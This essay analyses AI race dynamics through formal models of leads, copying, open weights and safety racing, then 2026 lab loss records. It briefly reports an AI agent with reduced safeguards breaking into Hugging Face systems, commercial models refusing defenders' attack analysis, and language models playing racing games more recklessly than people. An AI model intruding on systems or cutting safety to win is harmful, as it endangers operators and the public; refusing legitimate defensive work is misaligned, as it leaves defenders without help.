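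The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* treats speed and concentration as separate questions and arranges five scenarios by both. In the slowest, "Plateau", models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026, American investment stalls, and by 2027 small local models built on open releases are the centre of the industry. Its opening has already proved wrong, as American companies greatly increased their spending in 2026 and AI was proving dozens of specialised theorems by the summer. A slow takeoff could still happen from this much higher starting point. It would give open developers years to copy each advance, and would probably leave several companies near the frontier for as long as they could pay for the chips. Lifland considers slow takeoffs plausible but harder to analyse and less urgent, so his group has written the least detailed scenarios for the futures with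 the most room for open models.

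## Formal models of leads, copying and racing

The length of a takeoff matters so much because a speed-up turns a small lag in time into a large gap in progress. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one unit of progress a month, and the follower is four months, or 4 units, behind. Past a certain threshold, AI does enough of the research to make progress five times faster. When the follower reaches that threshold, four months after the leader, the leader is 20 units ahead, although the lag is still four months. With a 12-month lag, the gap would grow from 12 units to 60.

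From then on, both developers gain 5 units a month and the gap stays the same. How much the gap matters depends on how far away the important capabilities are. If superintelligence lies 15 units past the threshold, the leader reaches it in three months, before the follower has sped up. If it lies 100 units past, the leader needs 20 months, and by then the follower has covered 80 units.

### What copying changes

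Now suppose that a quarter of whatever the leader gains each month reaches the follower, through published papers, departing staff or distillation. Before the leader crosses the threshold, the follower gains one unit a month, 0.75 from its own research and 0.25 from the leader's. When the leader crosses and speeds up to 5 units a month, the copied part rises to 1.25, so the follower gains 2 units a month before crossing the threshold itself. It crosses two months after the leader, when the leader is only 10 units past the threshold.

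| Starting gap | Share copied | Follower crosses after | Gap at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | none | 4 months | 20 units |
| 4 units | a quarter | 2 months | 10 units |
| 4 units | half | 1.3 months | 6.7 units |
| 12 units | none | 12 months | 60 units |
| 12 units | a quarter | 6 months | 30 units |
| 12 units | half | 4 months | 20 units |

In general, if the starting gap is L, the leader speeds up k times and the follower copies a share s of the leader's gains, the gap when the follower crosses is:

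kL / (1 + (k − 1)s)

The gap grows in proportion to k if the follower doesn't copy, but copying keeps it from exceeding L/s, however fast the leader goes. At the fiftyfold speed of *AI 2027*, a gap of 4 units would become 200 without copying but only about 15 if the follower copied a quarter.

This protection lasts only while the leader's new results reach the follower. If the leader stops publishing and selling its best models at the threshold, the follower advances only by its own 0.75 units a month. It then takes 5.3 months to cross the threshold, and by then the leader is almost 27 units past it. A follower that had done all its own research would have been only 20 units behind.

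The best open weights come from followers, so they mostly help other developers. A third developer that was 12 months behind could download the follower's model and cut its gap in AI capabilities to about four months. Its gap at the threshold would then be 20 units instead of 60. This assumes that it has the chips and staff to do research at the follower's pace.

### RAND's model of two economies

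The example treats speed as given, but *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models where the speed comes from. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't realistically restore the balance. It needn't involve force, and the leader may not have intended it.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they use it (z), in the hardware to run it (h) and in ordinary capital such as machines and buildings (κ). All the gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The income gap, y, is 0.3κ + 0.7(x + z). The other three gaps change each year as follows:

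change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ξ + λz·z + ρ·x − τ·(z − h, if positive)

change in h = ψ + λh·h + μ·y

φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after 3 to 24 months. Each λ describes what a gap does by itself. A negative λ means it shrinks, because the follower imitates and catches up, and a positive λ means it feeds on itself. The remaining letters link the gaps. Better AI leads to wider use (ρ), wider use teaches developers how to improve the AI (β), and higher income buys more hardware (μ). The τ term holds back the spread of AI when there aren't enough chips and data centres to run it.

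In the simplest case, with plentiful hardware and capital that adjusts quickly, a lead dies away if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the economies converge, because the product of β and ρ (0.01) is smaller than the product of λx and λz (0.04). If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product rises to 0.09 and the gap widens without limit, even though neither gap would have grown alone. An early lead can therefore become permanent without an intelligence explosion.

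A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead. If the leader's AI income lets it buy chips faster than the follower can afford to, its hardware advantage supports wider use, better AI and more income. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the divergence between the two but does not prevent it.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. The two economies converged in 21 percent of runs. In 51 percent, the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich as the follower. In the other 28 percent, the economies were diverging, but so slowly that the leader ended up on average only about 30 percent richer.

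| What drove the gap to 100-fold | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A self-reinforcing lead in AI quality (λx above zero) | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Wider use and learning alone | 2 | 0.1% |

These percentages reflect the chosen parameter ranges more than the likelihood of each outcome. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had a positive value, and in this model a positive λx always produces divergence. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive λx, only 82 reached a 100-fold gap. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether a lead in AI speeds up the leader's AI research more than imitation slows the gap's growth. Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible dynamics, not a forecast.

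In this model, the length of the head start had little effect on whether the gap between leader and follower eventually closed. About a fifth of runs converged whether the head start lasted three months or two years. But a longer head start made the outcome more extreme, raising the share of 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 percent when capital moved quickly.

The simulated changes are also slow compared with takeoff scenarios. Even with a self-reinforcing lead, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich. A follower would have time to respond if it could find an effective response.

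### Why the follower should act early

Sytsma reran the simulations that had ended in a 100-fold gap, but let the follower intervene with one of two policy packages once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each package kept the gap below 100-fold.

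| Package | With a self-reinforcing AI lead | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium strength | 1% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

The difference between the columns follows from the equations. Medium-strength denial lowers λx by 0.04. If λx was 0.30, it falls to 0.26, and the gap keeps growing almost as fast. Without a self-reinforcing lead, the same package may weaken the links between the gaps enough to make the system converge again.

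Acting early helps because a policy changes how fast the gap grows but doesn't remove the gap that already exists. On a logarithmic scale, a leader that is five times as rich has already gone 35 percent of the way to a 100-fold lead, and the larger gap adds more each year. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the cases with a self-reinforcing lead when it began early but only 12 percent when it began at the fivefold mark, and stronger measures did little to make up for a late start.

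In the present race, however, the leader is the United States, which also has the most control over advanced chips. China has few ways to deny it hardware, so the more effective of the two packages is the harder one for China to use.

### Open weights in RAND's equations

Sytsma doesn't model open weights, but they would mainly make λx more negative, since a follower that can download good models falls behind less quickly. They would also make λz more negative, because the follower could use AI without training it. They wouldn't directly help with hardware, so a follower with free models and few chips would still be limited by the τ term.

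The size of the effect on λx matters. The fastest imitation in Sytsma's range, a λx of −0.30, takes about 2.3 years to halve a gap in AI quality. DeepSeek published a reasoning model comparable to o1 within months of OpenAI's announcement, so AI ideas may spread much faster than that. If imitation halved the gap every six months, λx would be about −1.4. With λz at −0.2, the economies would then converge even if β and ρ were both 0.5, whereas they would diverge if λx were −0.30. But short lags between releases do not measure λx directly, because the leader's new research keeps reopening the gap while the follower closes it.

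Open weights would also lower the top of Sytsma's range. Sytsma gets 0.50 by assuming that only the leader automates AI research, making its software progress four times as fast; that half of this progress matters for AI quality; and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives imitation. If only a tenth survived, the top value would be about 0.21. The gap would still reinforce itself, but it would take 3.3 years to double instead of 1.4.

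Both changes rely on λx staying constant however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if imitation grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would tend to settle at a very large but finite size. Likewise, the gap in the copying example can never exceed L/s.

The assumption that only the leader automates research is the hardest to reconcile with several close competitors. If two or three companies automate research within weeks of one another, the first gains only a small, brief advantage. The model also treats each economy as a single actor that reinvests part of its income, but America's gains go to rival companies. These companies hire one another's staff and read the same papers, so gaps between them probably close faster than gaps between countries. The United States could pull away from China in the way Sytsma describes while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed level with one another.

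### Cheaper training helps leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shows why a common argument for several leaders, that training keeps getting cheaper, is only partly right. Better chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

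The saving lets more developers afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives a developer that spends the same as before a better model, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, while everyone else gains access to older ones.

Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's quality for a tenth of that. If costs always fell at that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach each capability two years after the leader, and one with a hundredth would reach it four years after. The leader would benefit from the same savings and would have more capable models by then.

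The best open models of 2026 trailed by only months, although their developers had far less compute. Falling costs alone don't explain so short a lag unless they now fall much faster. The rest of the explanation must come from things the basic model leaves out, such as distillation and downloaded models. Pilz and colleagues add these later, and point out that when a developer releases its weights, others can avoid the investment altogether.

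They also describe conditions that change the size of the lead. It shrinks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little. The lead grows when leaders raise their spending faster than others or keep their algorithms secret. In direct contests such as financial trading, even a slightly better model can take most of the winnings. AI research, the field that matters most for a takeoff, seems to be far from any ceiling, so the access effect is unlikely to erase the leaders' advantage there.

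However, the model groups developers by budget and predicts that the richest group, rather than a single leader, gets there first. Five companies with similar budgets would all be in that group, and their order would depend on skill, luck and timing.

### Who gains by publishing weights

Copying from open models also requires somebody to publish them. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model publishing as a choice within the race. Each developer wants to maximise its lead over its best rival, or to minimise the gap if it is behind. Publishing benefits the developer through such things as outsiders' improvements and a reputation that attracts staff, but it also helps rivals. A developer should therefore publish if its own benefit exceeds the rise in its best rival's position.

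Suppose three developers stand at 10, 9 and 5 units, and publishing would move any of them forward by 1 unit. If the developer at 5 publishes, it reaches 6. The leader learns little from the release and moves only to 10.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 to 4.2. If the leader publishes, it reaches 11, but the developer at 9 might learn 3 units from the release, reach 12 and take first place.

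This fits the present pattern fairly well, since the leaders keep their best models closed and most of their followers publish theirs. Meta fits less well, because it withheld Muse Spark while it was behind. The formal model leaves out revenue, which may explain why Meta is an exception.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a similar result by analyzing profits. The further a company's model is ahead of the free alternatives, the more the company gains by keeping it closed, and a company with a large lead may even benefit from making the open-source community less efficient. Both models imply that open releases are least likely to continue when they would matter most. For example, Moonshot would have much less reason to publish its weights if it drew level with Anthropic.

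Open releases also change how much a closed company gains by racing. The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* assumes that customers pay only for the amount by which a closed model beats the best free one. Suppose the company's model is worth 50, the free one 40, and an upgrade would be worth 60. Upgrading raises daily revenue from 10 to 20, a gain of 10. If the free model improves to 55, the old closed model earns nothing and the upgrade earns 5, so the gain from upgrading is halved. If the free model improved only to 48, the gain would still be 10, because upgrading would raise revenue from 2 to 12.

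The logic holds for companies that race for profit, but a government might draw the opposite conclusion. If an open release brings a government's researchers close to the frontier, that government may decide that a race it had dismissed is worth entering.

### Whom withholding delays

When a leader withholds a model's weights, the people this delays have different alternatives for getting similar capabilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for a finished model that could help with both attack and defence, such as one that finds software flaws. Skilled attackers might steal the weights, distill the model or use a foreign one. Defenders in small organisations usually can't, and casual attackers have the fewest alternatives.

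| Variable | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| λS | Rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute | 0.95 a year (average wait 12.6 months) |
| λD | Rate at which defenders find one | 0.70 a year (average wait 17 months) |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders turn early access into protection | 2.5 a year (average wait 5 months) |
| η | Extra protection from having many independent defenders | 0.55 |
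| m | Harm from casual attackers after an unrestricted release | 0.62 a year |
| δ | Share of casual misuse that built-in safeguards deter | 62% |
| f | Share of defensive value lost to those safeguards | 13% |
| I | One-off cost because nobody can recall the weights | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |

Commey chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. Welfare is the benefit of access minus harm, added up over time with later years counting for less, minus the one-off cost.

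If a model is worth q to somebody who has it, releasing it adds q·e^(−λt) to that person's expected capability at time t, where e^(−λt) is the chance that they would otherwise still have no substitute. With the values above, and if the model is equally useful to both, release adds 39 percent of q to a skilled attacker's expected capability after one year and 50 percent to a defender's, so withholding delays defenders more. With λS at 0.2 and λD at 1.5, release adds 82 percent for the attacker and 22 percent for the defender, so withholding mainly delays attackers. For a casual attacker with no other source, release adds nearly all of q in both cases.

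Commey compares four policies at the starting values and at 2,048 other combinations.

| Policy | Welfare at starting values | How often best | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, attackers who find substitutes quickly |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from wide defensive access |
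| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe misuse, attackers who find substitutes slowly |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

The shares depend on the ranges chosen for the variables, so they are not probabilities. When Commey widened those ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3 percent of cases and safeguarded open weights in 33.4 percent. The conditions in the last column are more informative. For example, an early-access period works only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λS = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

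*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) provides stronger support for giving defenders a head start. In its game, public release leads to a Red Queen's race, in which attackers and defenders both improve and neither gets ahead, while a temporary capability lead for defenders improves welfare. Commey's model adds the possibility that attackers obtain a similar AI model from someone else during the head start.

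That possibility grows with the number of developers, because the rates for separate sources add up. If one laboratory has the capability and attackers can get it at a rate of 0.3 a year, they wait 3.3 years on average. If four laboratories have it, each an independent source at the same rate, the average wait falls to ten months. The same calculation applies to a rival developer trying to copy the model. Withholding a model can therefore delay others by years when its developer is the lone leader, but by very little when the developer is one of four close competitors, unless the other three withhold theirs too. In practice the sources are not fully independent, since the same law or break-in technique could affect several laboratories at once.

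Safeguards on AI models can hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, and the company's security team asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. According to Commey, the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines. OpenAI later said that an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible for the break-in. The incident shows that a model months behind the frontier can be more useful than a better one that refuses, but one case can't establish how often this happens.

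### More racers and less safety

Having more competitors seems to protect against a single dominant leader, but it may also make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

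Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the best team leads the second by d. If the best team chooses safety s, the second can win by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Winning is then worth about s − d to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore prefers to cut safety and win whenever e·s is greater than d, so the best team can't stay in front with a safety level above d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5.

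The more teams there are, the closer in skill the best two are likely to be. The table gives the results for total enmity when each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Safety if nobody knows any team's skill | Average safety if everybody knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Teams are also less safe when they know where their rivals stand. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a definite reason to cut a precaution, while one that doesn't know its position can only guess whether cutting it would change the result. The danger is smaller if skill varies more between teams, because the leader is then usually further ahead.

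Taken literally, this model predicts almost no precautions in the race of late 2026, in which several companies are close together and each can see from public leaderboards where it stands. But Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months, and several companies test their models at length before release. The model leaves out laws, customers who want reliable products, and accidents too small to end the race but large enough to hurt the company responsible. It also assumes one prize and one winner. If the companies expect to go on competing for years, a few weeks' delay hurts them much less.

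In this model, an open-weight release reduces safety if it helps the second team. A release that only lifts a distant team from tenth place to fifth makes no difference when everyone knows the rankings, because safety then depends only on the leader's lead over the second team.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom applies similar reasoning to several kinds of openness. He expects more openness to have mostly good effects in the short term and complicated ones in the long term. Sharing safety methods and being open about goals look beneficial in both periods. Sharing source code and scientific results could make the race so close, just as advanced AI arrives, that any developer that paused for safety would lose. This depends on what the release contains, since months-old weights help a close rival less than the research behind the newest model would.

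Experiments give some support to the idea that competition weakens safety, but they suggest that the pressure is greatest on whoever is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, a 2026 experiment, pairs of people played rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Players who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which a safe round brings 1 unit of progress and an unsafe round brings 1.5, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. A player who is one unit behind therefore needs two unsafe rounds to catch up with a rival who keeps choosing safe development. Language models followed more extreme strategies than people did. These games leave out almost everything about real companies, but the results suggest that the second and third developers should be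 watched as closely as the first.

The time a leader can spend on safety depends on the follower's lag in months, not on the gap in units. In the example with a fivefold speed-up, the leader is 20 units ahead after the threshold but can still pause for only four months before the follower catches up, though AI might help it do more safety work in that time. If the follower has been copying a quarter of the leader's gains, the leader is only 10 units ahead. During a pause the follower has nothing new to copy and gains 3.75 units a month from its own research, so the safe pause shrinks to about 2.7 months. Copying therefore makes a single dominant leader less likely and leaves the leader less time for safety work.

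## Records of AI research speeding up inside leading labs

A small lead becomes decisive only if the leader's research speeds up well before its rivals' does. Until late 2026, outsiders could look for such a speed-up only in the models that companies chose to release. Then OpenAI and Anthropic published internal records of their progress, twelve days apart.

### OpenAI's loss record

Both records measure pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. To find the loss, testers show the model text that it didn't see in training and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is an average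 over all n tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's loss figures on text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The (geometric) average probability given to the right token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 48 percent for the unreleased model. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics within this range, at a loss of about 0.76.

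METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 released models (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. If the rate since February 2026 held, its models would reach that range between February and March 2027.

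### Why sevenfold overstates the speed-up

The figure of seven depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's range is four to ten, and that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own shows a break at the same time. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to reason, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves.

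OpenAI's older models show how far the two measures can diverge. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so doesn't affect the loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore doesn't show that the speed of AI progress changed sevenfold.

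The measurement is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. It also notes that the figures may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The newer method tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to guess. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later fall look steeper by comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts it.

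A more serious objection is that OpenAI may have been catching up. Its loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace, and the results arrived together because OpenAI could finally use them in a large training run. gw considers this the default explanation, and it fits the timing well. If it is right, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research.

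### One speed-up each

Anthropic's record gives some support to the catching-up explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, includes the company's own loss curve. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. The two companies used different texts, so 0.237 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.761, but the shapes of the curves are still informative. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

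Capability scores also suggest that laboratories sped up at different times. In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Because Anthropic had started from a slightly higher rate, it then caught up with OpenAI and took the lead. Each company appears to have doubled its pace only once, whereas a new, general acceleration caused by AI agents should have doubled the frontier's pace a second time, to four times the original. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both companies' doublings and that Anthropic's just came later.

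METR has investigated Anthropic's speed-up from the inside. dprkay (2026) reports in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused it. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and got different answers. A sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.6 times as fast as before, fits about as well as METR's doubling. The error bars are wide enough that part of the pattern could be noise. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them called it the biggest.

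On three of four measures, Epoch AI likewise found an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers had been training them for.

Progress at Anthropic has therefore probably sped up by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and some of that may be a one-off gain. If a leader doubles its speed and a follower five months behind copies nothing, the follower will be behind by ten months of progress at the old rate by the time it speeds up too. At the fiftyfold speed in *AI 2027*, it would be behind by about 21 years of such progress. The recorded acceleration is far too small to produce a single leader, although the multiplier in *AI 2027* was also only 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 a year later.

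### Frontier models from modest training runs

Kaplan also wrote that most of the recent growth in capability has come from better algorithms, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

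backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that Fable 5, one of the largest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also guesses that methods developed since then are three times as efficient, in which case a model as good as Fable 5 would now take 10²⁶.

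Chinese developers have enough hardware for a run of that size. It is about four times Cunningham's estimate for the main training run of Kimi K3, so the 50,000 Nvidia chips that could in theory finish Kimi K3's run in five days would need about three weeks. But developing a training method takes more compute than using it once it is known. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

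### Copied or kept secret

Anthropic's figures are good news for Moonshot and DeepSeek if they can learn its efficient training methods, because they would then not need as many chips as Anthropic has. If Anthropic can keep those methods secret, the same figures imply a lead that rivals cannot close by spending more. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledges that it cannot see their data. Outsiders badly misjudged Anthropic's compute, which suggests that it can keep at least some secrets.

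In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much newer data and newer model recipes (the architecture, settings and training procedure) each improved training efficiency. They took one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

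Training data is harder to copy than a model's architecture. An engineer who changes jobs can remember the architecture, and anyone can read it from a published model, but neither gives a rival the filtered text the model was trained on. Distillation partly gets around this by extracting what the model learned. However, everything in the experiment was public, so it can't show how much companies gain from private data. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶.

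Some methods also bring larger gains in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design saves 10 percent on a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A small developer that copied the design perfectly would gain little. This is a bigger obstacle for university groups than for Moonshot, whose runs are already within a few multiples of Anthropic's in size.

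The history of reasoning models suggests that ideas spread quickly but take much longer to use well. Anthropic had reportedly reproduced OpenAI's method within two weeks of the announcement of o1, but if nostalgebraist is right, it took another year to get the full speed-up from it. According to gw, OpenAI struggled with pretraining for two years while Anthropic's loss kept falling. Both labs are among the richest in the world and they hire from each other, so a year is a long time to hold an advantage. Neither turned its advantage into a lasting lead, because the other was ahead in something else.

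### Models that only insiders use

A leader could also be getting further ahead with models it has not released. Anthropic's December figures include three such models, which allows the first estimate of how far a lab's best model is ahead of its products.

| Anthropic model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
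| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2 was still Anthropic's best released model in early December, but the company had a better one internally from September. By November it had another, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's chart, 6.9 points is roughly twelve weeks of progress.

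OpenAI's unreleased model seems to be ahead of its public products by a similar amount. The model's loss was 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about ten weeks of progress at the 2026 rate. This estimate is rougher because OpenAI gave no capability score for the model. Google has published neither a loss nor a capability score for an unreleased model.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a restricted model. It was ahead of any model on public sale for at most 105 days, counted from the day Anthropic's staff first had it to the public release of Fable 5, which was about as capable. Its lead in cyber skills was shorter because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in April.

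Hidden leads of about three months matter for open models because a follower that has just matched Fable 5.2 would still need about three months of progress at Anthropic's pace to match the model Anthropic had internally in November. But hidden models don't put one leader ahead of another if their hidden leads are about the same length. There is also no sign yet that these leads are growing, since Mythos Preview's 105 days came before any of the three unreleased models in the table.

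### How close the leaders are

Public leads have been short in Epoch AI's record of top scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for 16 days in spring 2025 before OpenAI's o3 passed it. Gemini 3 Pro regained first place for Google on 18 November 2025 with 153.1 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later with 155.1, though the margins of error on those two scores overlap.

By late 2026 the order had changed again and Anthropic led, but the gaps were still small. Willison (2026) noted in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. On Anthropic's index the difference was 3 points, or five to six weeks of progress. Even that may overstate the lead, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay pretraining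 its next frontier model by at least six weeks, about the length of its lead, to work on security and safety.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month. The problem, open in mathematics since the late 1970s, is an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure can compute a quantity called the permanent with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

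Releasing proofs on the same day doesn't show that two companies found them on the same day, because one may have held back a finished proof until the other published. Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which a laboratory tries harder once a rival has shown that something is possible. Neither possibility weakens the case for parity much, since OpenAI either had the proof already or produced it within hours. A stronger objection is that mathematics is unusually suitable for reinforcement learning, because a computer can check a proof. Two companies could be equally good at mathematics and still differ in how well their models choose experiments, a skill that matters more for AI research.

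### Lambert's two growth paths

Parity among American companies doesn't guarantee that open models will keep up with them. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, Lambert (June 2026) argued that open and closed models will grow at different rates, mainly for economic reasons. People who rely on programming agents will always pay more for the best one, because a better agent visibly increases what they get done. That money pays for more data, researchers and compute. Lambert also expects the leading companies to delay selling their best models to other developers, partly to prevent distillation. The result would be a small group of frontier companies, similar to today's cloud computing market.

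Lambert adds a technical mechanism in his list of bets for Interconnects. Models now improve by practising realistic tasks, and a company whose agents do real work for millions of people can learn from what those users accept or reject. A developer that publishes weights doesn't see how other people use them. The advantage would grow with market share, and labs that are behind could not get it by downloading a model.

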